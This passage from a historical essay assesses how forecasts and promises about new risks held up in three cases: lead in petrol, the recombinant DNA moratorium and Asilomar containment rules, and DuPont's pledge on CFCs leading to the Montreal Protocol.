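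Kehoe was simultaneously a professor at Cincinnati, director of a laboratory named after Kettering and medical director of the Ethyl company. For about four decades his group dominated research on lead. He fed volunteers lead or had them breathe it, sometimes for years, and his work set the threshold for poisoning in adults at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. Kovarik reports that a Public Health Service official later called it "extremely unusual in medical research" for one small group to do all the work in a field. Kovarik is a severe critic of the industry, but the government's own account matches his on the missing public research.

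That account dates from January 1959. The Ethyl company wanted to raise the limit on tetraethyl lead from three to four cubic centimetres per gallon, and asked the Surgeon General for advice. American consumption of the additive had risen from 700,000 pounds in 1924 to a peak of 510 million pounds in 1956. An advisory committee met for two days and found it "regrettable" that nobody had carried out the investigations recommended in 1926, because measurements of lead in people's bodies since then would have allowed a more objective decision. The U.S. Public Health Service reported that there had been no studies of large population groups. Whatever happened to the request to Congress, it did not lead to the research it was meant to fund.

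The committee said a conclusive answer was impossible and that some authorities thought people were already close to the tolerable limit of lead, but it accepted the increase. It asked the industry to raise the amount gradually and the Public Health Service to start measuring lead in city air and in people "without further delay". Kehoe assured the committee that his methods could establish the effects of the change before any harm occurred, though he acknowledged that there might be an effect nobody yet suspected.

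The prediction that monitoring would continue was wrong. Kehoe's studies of workers are some evidence for it, but the 1926 committee had wanted to know whether leaded petrol endangered the general public, and for more than thirty years no public body carried out a study that could answer that question. Hamilton was right to predict that vigilance would not last, although the companies took better care of their own workers than she might have expected.

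The committee's judgement of safety concerned the hazard, not how careful people would be, so it needs a separate assessment. The committee was right that two years' use had produced no recognised poisoning in the men it studied. But its judgement was a poor guide to what would happen when nearly every car in the country burned leaded petrol, as the committee had warned it might be.

### Patterson and the phase-out

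The Public Health Service finally surveyed three cities around 1961 and found high levels of lead in the air and in many people's blood. By then Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, had worked out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites. Lead from the air, the water and his own hair had kept contaminating his samples, so he developed much stricter methods to keep it out. Using them, he found that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level of lead.

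In 1965 Patterson reported that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times its natural level of lead, and argued that people were suffering "severe chronic lead insult". If he was right, the people Kehoe had used as a normal standard were contaminated. Patterson's measurements removed the main reason for calling the lead natural, though they did not show how much harm it was doing. Kehoe reviewed the article before publication and called Patterson "woefully ignorant", but recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Later work on Arctic ice and deep-sea sediments supported Patterson.

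In the 1970s the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues collected teeth from 2,500 primary-school children, because teeth record past exposure to lead better than blood does. The more lead the teeth contained, the worse the children did at school, even after the researchers allowed for social background.

By then carmakers also had a reason to want lead out of petrol. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in other exhaust gases, and the catalytic converters that General Motors favoured stopped working when lead coated them. General Motors and Standard Oil had sold the Ethyl company in 1962, so they no longer had its profits to protect. New American cars began to need unleaded petrol in 1975.

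The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also acted against lead itself. In 1973 it ordered refiners to cut the amount of lead in petrol in stages. The average gallon then contained 2.2 grams, and American cars were using about 200,000 tons of lead a year, compared with the 50,000 tons that had worried Aub in 1925. The Ethyl company sued and won at first, but in 1976 the full appeals court upheld the rules. It held that the law was precautionary, so the EPA did not need to prove actual harm before acting, which reversed the rule Kehoe had stated half a century earlier.

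His promise that sales would stop "from that moment" failed, and Cumming was wrong to expect that nobody would have to force the companies. Ethyl could reply that it had never accepted the evidence of danger. But the promise let the company judge whether its own condition had been met, so it could keep selling as long as there was doubt.

The limit fell to 0.1 grams per gallon in January 1986, and the United States banned the last leaded petrol for road vehicles ten years later. In the mid-1970s the average American child under six had 16.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. By 1996 the average was 3.6, according to Kovarik. Americans were also getting less lead from paint and food cans by then, so the phase-out of leaded petrol does not explain the whole fall. But blood lead also dropped in many other countries as they gave up leaded petrol, which suggests that the phase-out explains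 much of it.

Most of Europe had banned leaded petrol by 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost a century after the discovery in Dayton. In 2026 many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel. The EPA concluded in 2023 that their emissions contribute to air pollution that endangers public health, and the American government and industry aim to replace the fuel by the end of 2030. A 2024 law requires airports that already sold leaded fuel to keep it available until then, unless they can offer an approved unleaded substitute.

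## Recombinant DNA, 1973 to today

The first warnings about recombinant DNA came before anyone had been harmed. They came from biologists in the field, some of whom were about to use the technique themselves, whereas the people who warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s were mostly outsiders.

To make recombinant DNA, a biologist uses an enzyme that cuts DNA at particular sequences and leaves sticky ends. Pieces with matching ends will join, whatever organisms they came from. The biologist usually inserts the foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries apart from its main chromosome, and puts the plasmid into a bacterium. As the bacterium multiplies, it copies the foreign gene too. Cohen's *The Manipulation of Genes* describes moving genes this way into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) from an unrelated bacterium, and then from a toad.

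*E. coli* was the standard laboratory bacterium, but it also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Biologists feared, among other accidents, that if someone gave *E. coli* a gene from a cancer virus, the altered bacteria might escape and spread the gene through the population. A worker who swallowed some might carry them out of the lab, since many biochemists still sucked up cultures through a glass tube.

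### Berg's postponed experiment

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer. That summer his student Janet Mertz described the work during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher teaching there, was appalled and telephoned Berg. Berg was annoyed but consulted colleagues, whose reactions were also mostly negative. One of them, David Baltimore of MIT, recalled that they thought the chance of harm was small "but could not argue that it was zero" (Grace, *The Asilomar Conference*, 2015).

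Berg made the hybrid molecule in 1972 but did not put it into *E. coli*. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says he had never planned to. But the biochemist Maxine Singer, in a 1975 account that Grace quotes, called inserting it the next logical step. If Singer was right, Berg held back from an experiment he would otherwise have done, and Mertz lost a good thesis project. Mertz did not want to be "the person who went ahead and created a monster", according to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), an article in the Science History Institute's magazine, *Distillations*.

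Pollack was modest about his part, saying that he was free to worry because he did not need the technique, and that "a shade comes over your eyes" when a problem affects your own work. Berg also noticed that scientists readily saw risks in other people's experiments but not in their own.

In 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, found a much simpler method, which Berg said "made it possible for anybody to do anything". Boyer described it that June at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids. The participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The two chairs, Singer and Söll (1973), wrote that some of the new molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked for a committee to study the problem.

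The academy put Berg in charge of it. By then scientists were asking for plasmids, some for the kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

### The halt of 1974

The committee published its answer, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, on 26 July 1974. It had eleven signatories, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA. They said they would put off two types of experiment and asked scientists around the world to join them. The first type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

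They said only that scientists should not lightly undertake a third type of experiment, putting ordinary animal DNA into bacterial plasmids. Baltimore later explained that the case against these experiments was more convoluted, so a strong line on them would have made the whole letter harder to accept. The moratorium therefore covered less than what worried the scientists, which helps to explain why people obeyed it.

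The halt was to last until the hazards were better understood or there were adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. This was roughly the reverse of Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol, which allowed sales to continue until someone demonstrated harm.

The signatories made a promise about their own work but could only advise other scientists, and nobody knew whether the rest of the field would go along. According to the historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, Baltimore worried whether such a small group could achieve a moratorium, and some people doubted that other scientists would accept the committee's standards.

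The signatories' promise held, and the doubters were wrong. Grace and the National Library of Medicine both report that everyone observed the moratorium. There were no inspections, and Grace's evidence comes from Berg and Singer, who helped to organise the process and had reason to be proud of it. But secret experiments would have been of limited use, since a scientist could not publish the results without admitting to the experiments.

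### Asilomar and the levels of containment

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the halt. A few lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. By the last evening the scientists had not agreed. Then the lawyers explained that anyone who fell ill might sue, and that government inspectors could enter laboratories and impose fines. Berg thought the lawyers' warnings changed the outcome.

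The organisers stayed up writing a statement. They expected to lose a vote on it, so they decided not to allow one. But Sydney Brenner, a fellow organiser, asked for a vote, and no more than five or six people opposed any part of the statement. Cohen, who voted against, later said that people with contrary views had been afraid to speak, so the vote may exaggerate how much the participants agreed, but the organisers' prediction of defeat was still wrong.

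Their statement ended the moratorium for most experiments and replaced it with containment, which means keeping the altered organisms in. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, matched the strictness of containment to the estimated risk:

| Risk | Main precautions, each level adding to the one above | Example |
|---|---|---|
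| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria | Most DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals |
| High | Airlocks, showers, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria | Adding antibiotic resistance to the most virulent human pathogens |
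| Too high for now | None adequate, so experiments wait | Toxin genes, or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens |

The weakened bacteria are biological containment, which was a newer idea than physical containment such as airlocks and gloves. A biologist removes a gene that the bacterium needs to make some nutrient, so it can live only where somebody supplies that nutrient and should starve if it gets into a sewer.

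The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biological research, turned these proposals into detailed guidelines. In July 1975 its advisory committee produced a draft so much weaker than the proposals that 48 biologists petitioned against it, and the committee then reviewed the draft. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, released the final version on 23 June 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, he released it before finishing the environmental impact statement because he judged it most urgent to let research proceed.

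The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a physical and a biological containment level. Physical containment ran from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (the methods used for the deadliest known pathogens). Biological containment ran from EK1 (the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*) to EK3. At EK2, no more than one bacterium in 100 million, on average, was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required researchers to check this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

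Two barriers can be far safer than one. If one bacterium in a thousand escapes from a laboratory, and one in 100 million of those survives, only one in 100 billion both escapes and survives, provided the two barriers fail independently.

But the EK2 figure may have been too optimistic. The geneticist George Church told Grace that he and his colleagues later tested disabled strains alongside broken cells of wild *E. coli*, which are common in guts and sewers. The disabled bacteria survived by feeding on what the broken cells released. The Asilomar statement's prediction that weakened organisms could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude" was probably too confident in this setting.

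### Cambridge and Congress

At Asilomar, Brenner warned that if the scientists did nothing, the public would condemn them and the government would interfere. They did act, so his forecast was never tested, but politicians still tried to interfere.

On the day the NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a containment laboratory. The mayor, Al Vellucci, had been talking about Frankenstein in the press. Two weeks later the council voted for a review board and a three-month moratorium, which it later extended to six months. The board of local residents, including a nun and an engineer, heard more than 100 hours of testimony. On its advice, Cambridge passed the first city law on recombinant DNA, which largely turned the NIH guidelines into local rules. The National Library of Medicine's statement that none of the federal,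 state or local controls proposed in the 1970s became law is true only of Congress.

In March 1977, Singer warned a colleague in Washington state that local control would produce a tangle of different rules (Singer 1977). Several other cities did consider restrictions. Representative Richard Ottinger proposed fines of up to $50,000 and prison for breaking the guidelines, and Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. Congress had 16 bills by 1978 and passed none of them.

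Kennedy dropped his own bill after scientists lobbied against it, and no accident had happened to keep up the pressure for a law. Berg later attributed the outcome mostly to money, saying that the founding of Genentech, the biotechnology company that Boyer co-founded, and its first sale of shares made lawmakers reluctant to prohibit anything. Genentech was founded in 1976, so its founding could have had that effect, but it did not sell shares to the public until October 1980, well after the bills had stalled.

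A 1977 forecast that outsiders would take control was therefore partly right. Cambridge passed a law, which mostly repeated what the scientists had already accepted, but Congress did not pass one.

### Compliance and breaches

The scientists argued that they could keep the research safe without a law. Singer defended the guidelines at the Cambridge hearings, and had written in 1976 that legislation would be inflexible, while the guidelines would change as knowledge grew. Singer worked at the NIH and the research community was promising to police itself, so this was an assurance about their own conduct.

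Some critics doubted that scientists would be careful. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, dismissed the guidelines as inadequate and called for broader restrictions. Singer and Berg replied that Sinsheimer was doing what they considered recombinant DNA experiments in his own laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine. Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist whose work had helped to reveal the structure of DNA, warned in a 1976 letter to Science that nobody can recall a new form of life. He was warning about the hazard more than predicting whether scientists would be careful. Many people also expected companies to ignore the guidelines, which bound only laboratories that took federal money.

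Scientists sometimes broke the rules. In early 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, put the rat gene for insulin into bacteria using material that the NIH had not yet certified. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported in October that the experiment had created no hazard, and that the researchers said they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their mistake. They then repeated the work with certified material and announced their success in May. The public learned of the breach only months later, even though the experiment was one of the best known of the year, which suggests that breaches in less prominent experiments could have gone unnoticed.

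Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* lists two more cases. In one, Harvard researchers did recombinant DNA experiments without the agreement that the NIH required from their university. In the other, known as the Cline case, patients in Israel and Italy with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, received recombinant DNA. All three cases came after the moratorium and broke rules that followed it.

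Companies behaved better than their critics expected. Berg and Baltimore both told Grace that industry followed the guidelines, and Berg thought it did so more faithfully than most universities. Companies had more money for secure buildings, and neighbours might have picketed a firm that visibly broke the rules. Neither man was neutral, but their reasons are plausible.

The assurance that scientists could keep their laboratories safe without a federal law held up for the accidents it covered. The precautions came before any harm and lasted until the NIH chose to relax them. Most laboratories apparently followed them, with few known breaches. But calling this "self-regulation" gives the scientists a little too much credit, because a government agency wrote the final rules and could cut off funding to anyone who broke them.

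### How the rules came down

The Asilomar statement had said that protection should start high and change as assessments of the risk changed. In February 1978 Berg drafted a sequel to the 1974 letter, saying that more than 250 studies had shown "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". He never published it, but by the end of that year the NIH had loosened the guidelines, especially for work with *E. coli*. The negotiations had been very slow, as Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*.

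In January 1980 the NIH moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Distillations reports that the guidelines stopped being mandatory in 1981, but a 2010 article that Grace quotes describes compliance as a condition of NIH funding, so the guidelines were probably loosened rather than made voluntary. By 2010 the NIH had revised them nearly 30 times, and by 2015 they placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

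The evidence in 1978 was weaker than Berg's figure makes it sound. Even if one study in a thousand had caused serious harm, there would have been a 78 percent chance of seeing none in 250. Cancer also takes years to develop. Krimsky points out that nobody was systematically checking laboratory workers for infection, although the Asilomar statement had recommended periodic health checks. The NIH sponsored some experiments on the risks, but in Krimsky's view they left core questions open. The 1926 committee on leaded petrol had also asked for research that was never properly done.

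In 1974 the Harvard bacteriologist Bernard Davis also argued on theoretical grounds that bacteria in the gut recombine DNA all the time, so if the new combinations had any advantage they would already be common. Biologists later established that microbes constantly take up foreign DNA, which supports his argument. By 2004, according to Berg, scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. The NIH was right to loosen the rules, even if it did so before it had very good evidence.

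The rules changed with experience, as the statement had predicted. It had predicted revisions "upward or downward", but the general trend was downward, so it is unknown whether the same scientists would have tightened the rules as readily if the evidence had pointed to greater risk.

### Three views of what the case shows

At a 2025 meeting at Asilomar, the historian Luis Campos described three competing versions of the story, as Cernea Clark reports in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (2025). In one, scientists governed themselves responsibly. In another, they needlessly disrupted their own work. In the third, an elite evaded outside control.

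Berg and Baltimore favour the first version. According to AI Impacts, Berg conceded in 2007 that he and his colleagues had "overestimated the risks", but thought it had been sensible to be cautious when they had no data. In 2015 he added that the committee's members had privately thought there was probably little or no risk, but that none of them could say it was zero.

Watson is the best-known supporter of the second view. He signed the 1974 letter, regretted it within months, and by 1977 was calling the whole affair "hopelessly overblown". He complained that for a couple of years he thought only about regulations, not science. The delay was real but short compared with the decades that lead stayed in petrol. Human insulin made with recombinant DNA reached clinical trials in 1980, five years after Asilomar.

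The third version is harder to answer. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's real legacy is a habit of scientific self-regulation. He thinks this can win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a time, but eventually produces distrust. Krimsky objects to what the organisers left out. Baltimore announced at the opening that the conference would not discuss military uses or the genetic engineering of people. The organisers defended this by saying that they knew about laboratory accidents and had no special authority on the rest. Alex Capron, a law professor, told them at the time that they weren't competent to weigh the risks against the benefits either, since that was a decision for society.

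The exclusion of weapons looks worst in hindsight. One of the conference's working groups had said that military use was perhaps the greatest danger, and urged governments to ban it by treaty. A suitable treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar, as Imperiale and Casadevall note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025). The Soviet Union was a party to it but went on to use recombinant DNA to engineer weapons. The outside world learned the details only after the Soviet state collapsed.

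The scientists kept their promises about laboratory safety, but the Soviet Union broke its promise, and the conference left major dangers of recombinant DNA unresolved. The case therefore supports only the conclusion that a profession can be careful about accidents that would hurt its own members first.

### Why it was easy to comply

Katja Grace studied Asilomar for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, to see what people preparing for other new risks might learn from it. Several of the features Grace identifies made it unusually easy for scientists to be cautious or unusually risky for them to ignore the agreed limits.

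Baltimore estimated that the NIH supplied more than 90 percent of the money for research at the time, and some large private funders agreed to require the same rules. This helps explain why scientists followed the guidelines, but not why they observed the 1974 moratorium, which nobody enforced. The small size of the field probably mattered more there. Few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and the signatories included many of the most respected people in molecular biology.

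There was also little money at stake yet. The drug company Eli Lilly sent someone to Asilomar because it sold insulin, but Berg recalled that for the first five or ten years most corporate laboratories had nobody who understood the technique. A scientist who waited seven months risked losing a race to publish, but had no product to withdraw or shareholders to answer to. The astronomer Martin Rees has argued that a voluntary consensus would be much harder to reach now because the field is larger and commercial pressure is stronger.

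Many of the scientists also wanted to write rules before Congress did, and the talk of lawsuits at Asilomar gave them a personal reason to agree. Such self-interest can produce real precautions, but it also encourages people to appear more in control than they are. The organisers declined to publish one working group's full report because it might look like a minority view.

These features were all present at once, so it is difficult to say which mattered most. Grace also doubts whether the scientists would have shut down a large part of their field if the danger had looked serious but uncertain. They had given up a few types of experiment for several months, which is weak evidence about what they would have done if stopping had meant losing their careers.

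### The meeting of 2025

More than 300 people attended the fiftieth-anniversary meeting in February 2025, including social scientists, artists and 60 younger participants. The agenda included biological weapons, AI in biology, synthetic cells and the release of engineered organisms outside the laboratory, so it covered much of what the first conference had excluded.

This meeting covered more topics than the 1975 one, which had only to settle whether to restart certain experiments, and that made agreement harder. It produced no common set of rules. Instead, participants drafted statements called "entreaties", each of which needed at least 30 authors or endorsers before publication. When they discussed the release of engineered organisms, they spent more time on how society should decide than on where to draw limits. Joff Silberg, a biologist at Rice University, said some people were frustrated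 that they had not got further, but he saw the meeting as the first leg of a relay race.

The microbiologist Michael Imperiale doubted anyone could repeat the 1975 conference, according to Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025). So few people did this work then, he said, that experts in one room could keep it more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and Imperiale no longer thinks researchers alone should decide how to use them.

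## CFCs and the ozone layer, 1974 to today

The chemists who raised the alarm about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the summer of 1974 could only publish their work and wait for manufacturers and governments to respond. They had less control than the biologists who called for a halt to experiments that same summer, since some of those experiments were the biologists' own.

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. The General Motors laboratories, which had also found the lead additive for petrol, discovered them in the 1920s. CFCs made good coolants for refrigerators because they were cheap and not poisonous. Other industries later used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow foam insulation and clean metal parts for electronics, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997). By the mid-1970s the chemical company DuPont, which sold CFCs as Freon, had more than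 half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

### How chlorine destroys ozone

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, published a calculation of what happens to CFCs after people release them. Near the ground the gases hardly react with anything, and rain does not wash them out. They drift upwards for years until they reach the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks chlorine atoms off them. This happens fastest 25 to 35 kilometres up, where there is a lot of ozone.

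Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule, and it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. A chlorine atom destroys it in two steps:

1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide. In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom to form O₂, which frees the chlorine to react with another ozone molecule. The net reaction is O₃ + O → 2O₂. The cycle stops for a while if the chlorine reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, but another reaction can release the chlorine again. One chlorine atom can therefore destroy a great many ozone molecules before it sinks to the lower atmosphere and rain removes it.

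Molina and Rowland estimated that the two main gases, CFC-11 and CFC-12, would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. The world made about 0.8 million tonnes of them in 1972, and at that rate concentrations would eventually reach 10 to 30 times their level at the time. On the same estimate, 70 to 91 percent of the gas released in 1974 would still be in the air in 1988. Waiting for proof of damage therefore meant accepting decades of further damage, even if emissions stopped once the proof arrived.

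The two chemists considered only reactions between gases. They noted that scientists knew almost nothing about how chlorine might react on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere, and this gap turned out to be important.

### DuPont's pledge

In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, petitioned for an immediate ban on CFC spray cans. It cited a prediction by Michael McElroy of Harvard that continued use at the current rate would thin the ozone layer by 10 percent within 15 years, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975). Raymond McCarthy, a DuPont vice president, told Congress that year that the theory was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor (1990). DuPont asked politicians to wait two or three years while industry-funded researchers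 settled the question.

On 30 June 1975 Du Pont said in a New York Times advertisement that "should reputable evidence show that some fluorocarbons cause a health hazard" by depleting the ozone layer, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". The Greenpeace paper *Du Pont* reproduces this wording. Maxwell and Briscoe, citing Physics Today's *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere* (1975), quote a broader version that covers threats to the environment as well as to health.

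"Reputable evidence" sounds like less than proof, so DuPont's promise was more generous than the one Robert Kehoe had made for leaded petrol. But DuPont did not say how much ozone loss would count as a hazard or who would judge the evidence, so in practice the company would decide. According to Greenpeace, a trade magazine two weeks later quoted DuPont's chairman, Irving Shapiro, calling the theory "a science fiction tale" and "utter nonsense". Greenpeace was hostile to DuPont, and the remark doesn't fit well with Maxwell and Briscoe's portrait of Shapiro as a man who preferred working with regulators to fighting them. If the quotation is accurate, though, Shapiro had already made up his mind about the theory.

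### A ban before anyone had measured a loss

A task force from about a dozen federal agencies spent four months reviewing the research in 1975. *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response* points out that nobody could yet establish the hazard conclusively. The task force recommended restrictions if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed its assessment. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission had petitions against aerosols but declined to ban them. It planned to make the industry improve the valves so that people would not spray themselves by mistake, according to *Aerosol Sprays*, a June 1975 newspaper report.

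Consumers and the companies that supplied retailers moved faster. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would give up CFC propellants. Other firms followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFCs in aerosols, and New York State required warning labels.

The academy reported in September 1976 that CFCs do deplete ozone and that the extra ultraviolet light will cause more skin cancer, according to a summary by Russell Train, head of the EPA, in his *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1976). Federal agencies proposed phasing out CFCs in aerosols that October, and a ban took effect in October 1978, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*.

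The American government acted four years after the first warning, on the strength of a calculation. At the time of the aerosol debate, no observations had confirmed any change in global ozone, as Resources' *Aerosol Sprays* stressed. This was real caution, and it came much faster than any action on leaded petrol. But the ban covered aerosols, the use that was easiest to give up, and left refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and electronics alone. European governments refused to copy it. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the ban.

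DuPont had promised to act on "reputable evidence", but it did not treat the academy's report as such. In 1979, according to Greenpeace, it was still saying that "no ozone depletion has ever been detected". Requiring detected depletion was a stricter standard, and it favored DuPont as a seller of CFCs. Molina and Rowland had warned that if an effect was observed, it would probably keep getting worse for some time.

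### The stall of the early 1980s

In November 1979 the academy raised its estimate of eventual ozone loss to about 16 percent. The EPA announced in April 1980 that it intended to freeze CFC production, and later outlined broader rules. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to resist the regulations.

The lobby needed little effort against further regulation, because public interest had faded once CFCs were out of spray cans and the Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, had little sympathy for new rules. The academy then cut its estimate to between 2 and 4 percent in reports of 1982 and 1983. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. The research had identified several candidates by then, but they were too toxic or too expensive, and Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that they "could never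 hope to compete" with CFCs on price.

DuPont had a reasonable case in 1983. The best available estimate had fallen by three quarters or more, and a company that promises to follow the evidence should be able to follow it in either direction. But the pledge gave no threshold, so nobody could say whether 16 percent had been enough to trigger it or whether 3 percent was too little. Meanwhile, production was growing again. By 1986, as DuPont acknowledged in a position statement that year, it had returned to its mid-1970s level because growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had made up for the lost aerosol use.

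A formal EPA finding from 1980 kept CFCs on the agenda in Washington. The agency had concluded that CFCs from refrigeration and other products endangered the public, which obliged it to regulate them under the Clean Air Act. When it did nothing, NRDC sued. NRDC says in *Clean Air Warrior* that it won a settlement requiring a decision on domestic production by 1986.

### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

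In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which did not require cuts in CFC production. Reagan called it "a foundation for global multilateral undertakings" when he asked the Senate to approve it that September (Reagan Library, *Consent of the Senate to Ratification*, 1985).

That spring British scientists had reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica disappeared each year as the sun returned. Nobody had predicted this. Scientists had expected a slow, slight decline over many decades. The explanation lay in the gap that Molina and Rowland had pointed out. NOAA (2026), the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency, explains that clouds form in the intensely cold stratosphere above Antarctica, and chlorine reacts on the cloud particles in ways that speed up the destruction of ozone. But in 1986 researchers were still arguing about whether chlorine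 or some natural process was the cause.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, worked out what growing CFC production would do to the ozone layer. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. They recommended holding production at its current level, and senior managers agreed. In September, after the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy had announced a change in its position, DuPont publicly supported an international limit.

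A limit on production would not have stopped chlorine from accumulating. Long-lived gases such as CFCs keep building up until emissions fall to the small amount the atmosphere can remove. EPA officials estimated that stopping the buildup would require an immediate 85 percent cut in emissions. The EPA wanted a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30. In its 1986 statement, DuPont still saw "no immediate hazard" from emissions at the time.

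On 16 September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 percent cut in CFC production by about the end of the century. The EPA estimated that this was too little even to stop CFCs from building up in the atmosphere. Still, Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in 1991 that knowledgeable observers had long thought such an agreement impossible. His recollection is plausible, given how far apart Europe and the United States had been since 1978, but he was writing after the event and had good reason to emphasise how hard the task had looked. Anyone who predicted that there would be no treaty was wrong, but the observers he describes are difficult to score without names and dates.

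A better-documented forecast came from the industry. In 1986 Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, believed that strict American regulation, which they did not want, was inevitable unless companies acted first. Because they acted on this forecast, it was never tested, and its verdict stays open.

### From refusal to agreement in March 1988

In early March 1988 Heckert, by then DuPont's chairman, replied to three senators who had asked the company to honour its 1975 pledge. He refused, saying that the evidence did not yet call for dramatic cuts.

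The evidence had in fact become much stronger since the treaty. Aircraft flying through the ozone hole had found chlorine monoxide, the product of the first step of Molina and Rowland's cycle. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists reviewing the measurements, reported that the northern hemisphere had already lost 1.7 to 3 percent of its ozone, and up to 6 percent in winter. Until then, people could think of ozone loss as an Antarctic problem or a future one.

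McFarland was the panel's only industry member. As soon as the report was public, he and Steed recommended drastic cuts, and senior managers accepted their advice within a week. On 24 March DuPont called for "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of the most damaging CFCs. The company said the new findings had convinced it that the treaty's 50 percent cut was too weak, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988).

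Heckert later said that as soon as hard evidence appeared, "we didn't hesitate to act". Another DuPont official testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt this account and argue that the company had chosen its direction in 1986 and the announcement only made it move faster. CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade, whereas DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with few competitors able to make them. One DuPont vice president urged his colleagues to make the announcement before a rival took the credit.

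These accounts are compatible, because managers who had worked out the commercial case two years earlier had no need to discuss it again. The speed of the decision suggests that the panel's report mattered, since the commercial case changed little between 4 March and 24 March.

DuPont kept its pledge in part. It gave up CFCs for good, but only after ozone loss had become measurable over much of the world. The company was eleven and a half years late if the academy's report of September 1976 counted as the "reputable evidence" its pledge required, but took nine days if nothing before the Trends Panel's report qualified. A business-school case published by INSEAD (2026) describes "nearly two decades of tergiversation", which is too harsh, since the announcement came only 14 years after the first warning.

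Production also continued after the phase-out was announced. In January 1990 DuPont testified that bringing the deadline forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects such industry warnings. A year later its executives were encouraging the EPA to move faster. President George Bush then set the end of 1995 as the deadline for ending American production, more than 20 years after the advertisement. The predicted disruption did not happen. CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator, and electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or found ways to skip cleaning altogether, without waiting for DuPont's replacement.

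### What the treaty achieved

Governments meeting in London in June 1990 agreed to end CFC production by 2000. They also set up a fund to help developing countries, which had done little to cause the problem and might otherwise have stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. Later meetings brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996 and gave developing countries until 2010. Every country has now joined the treaty.

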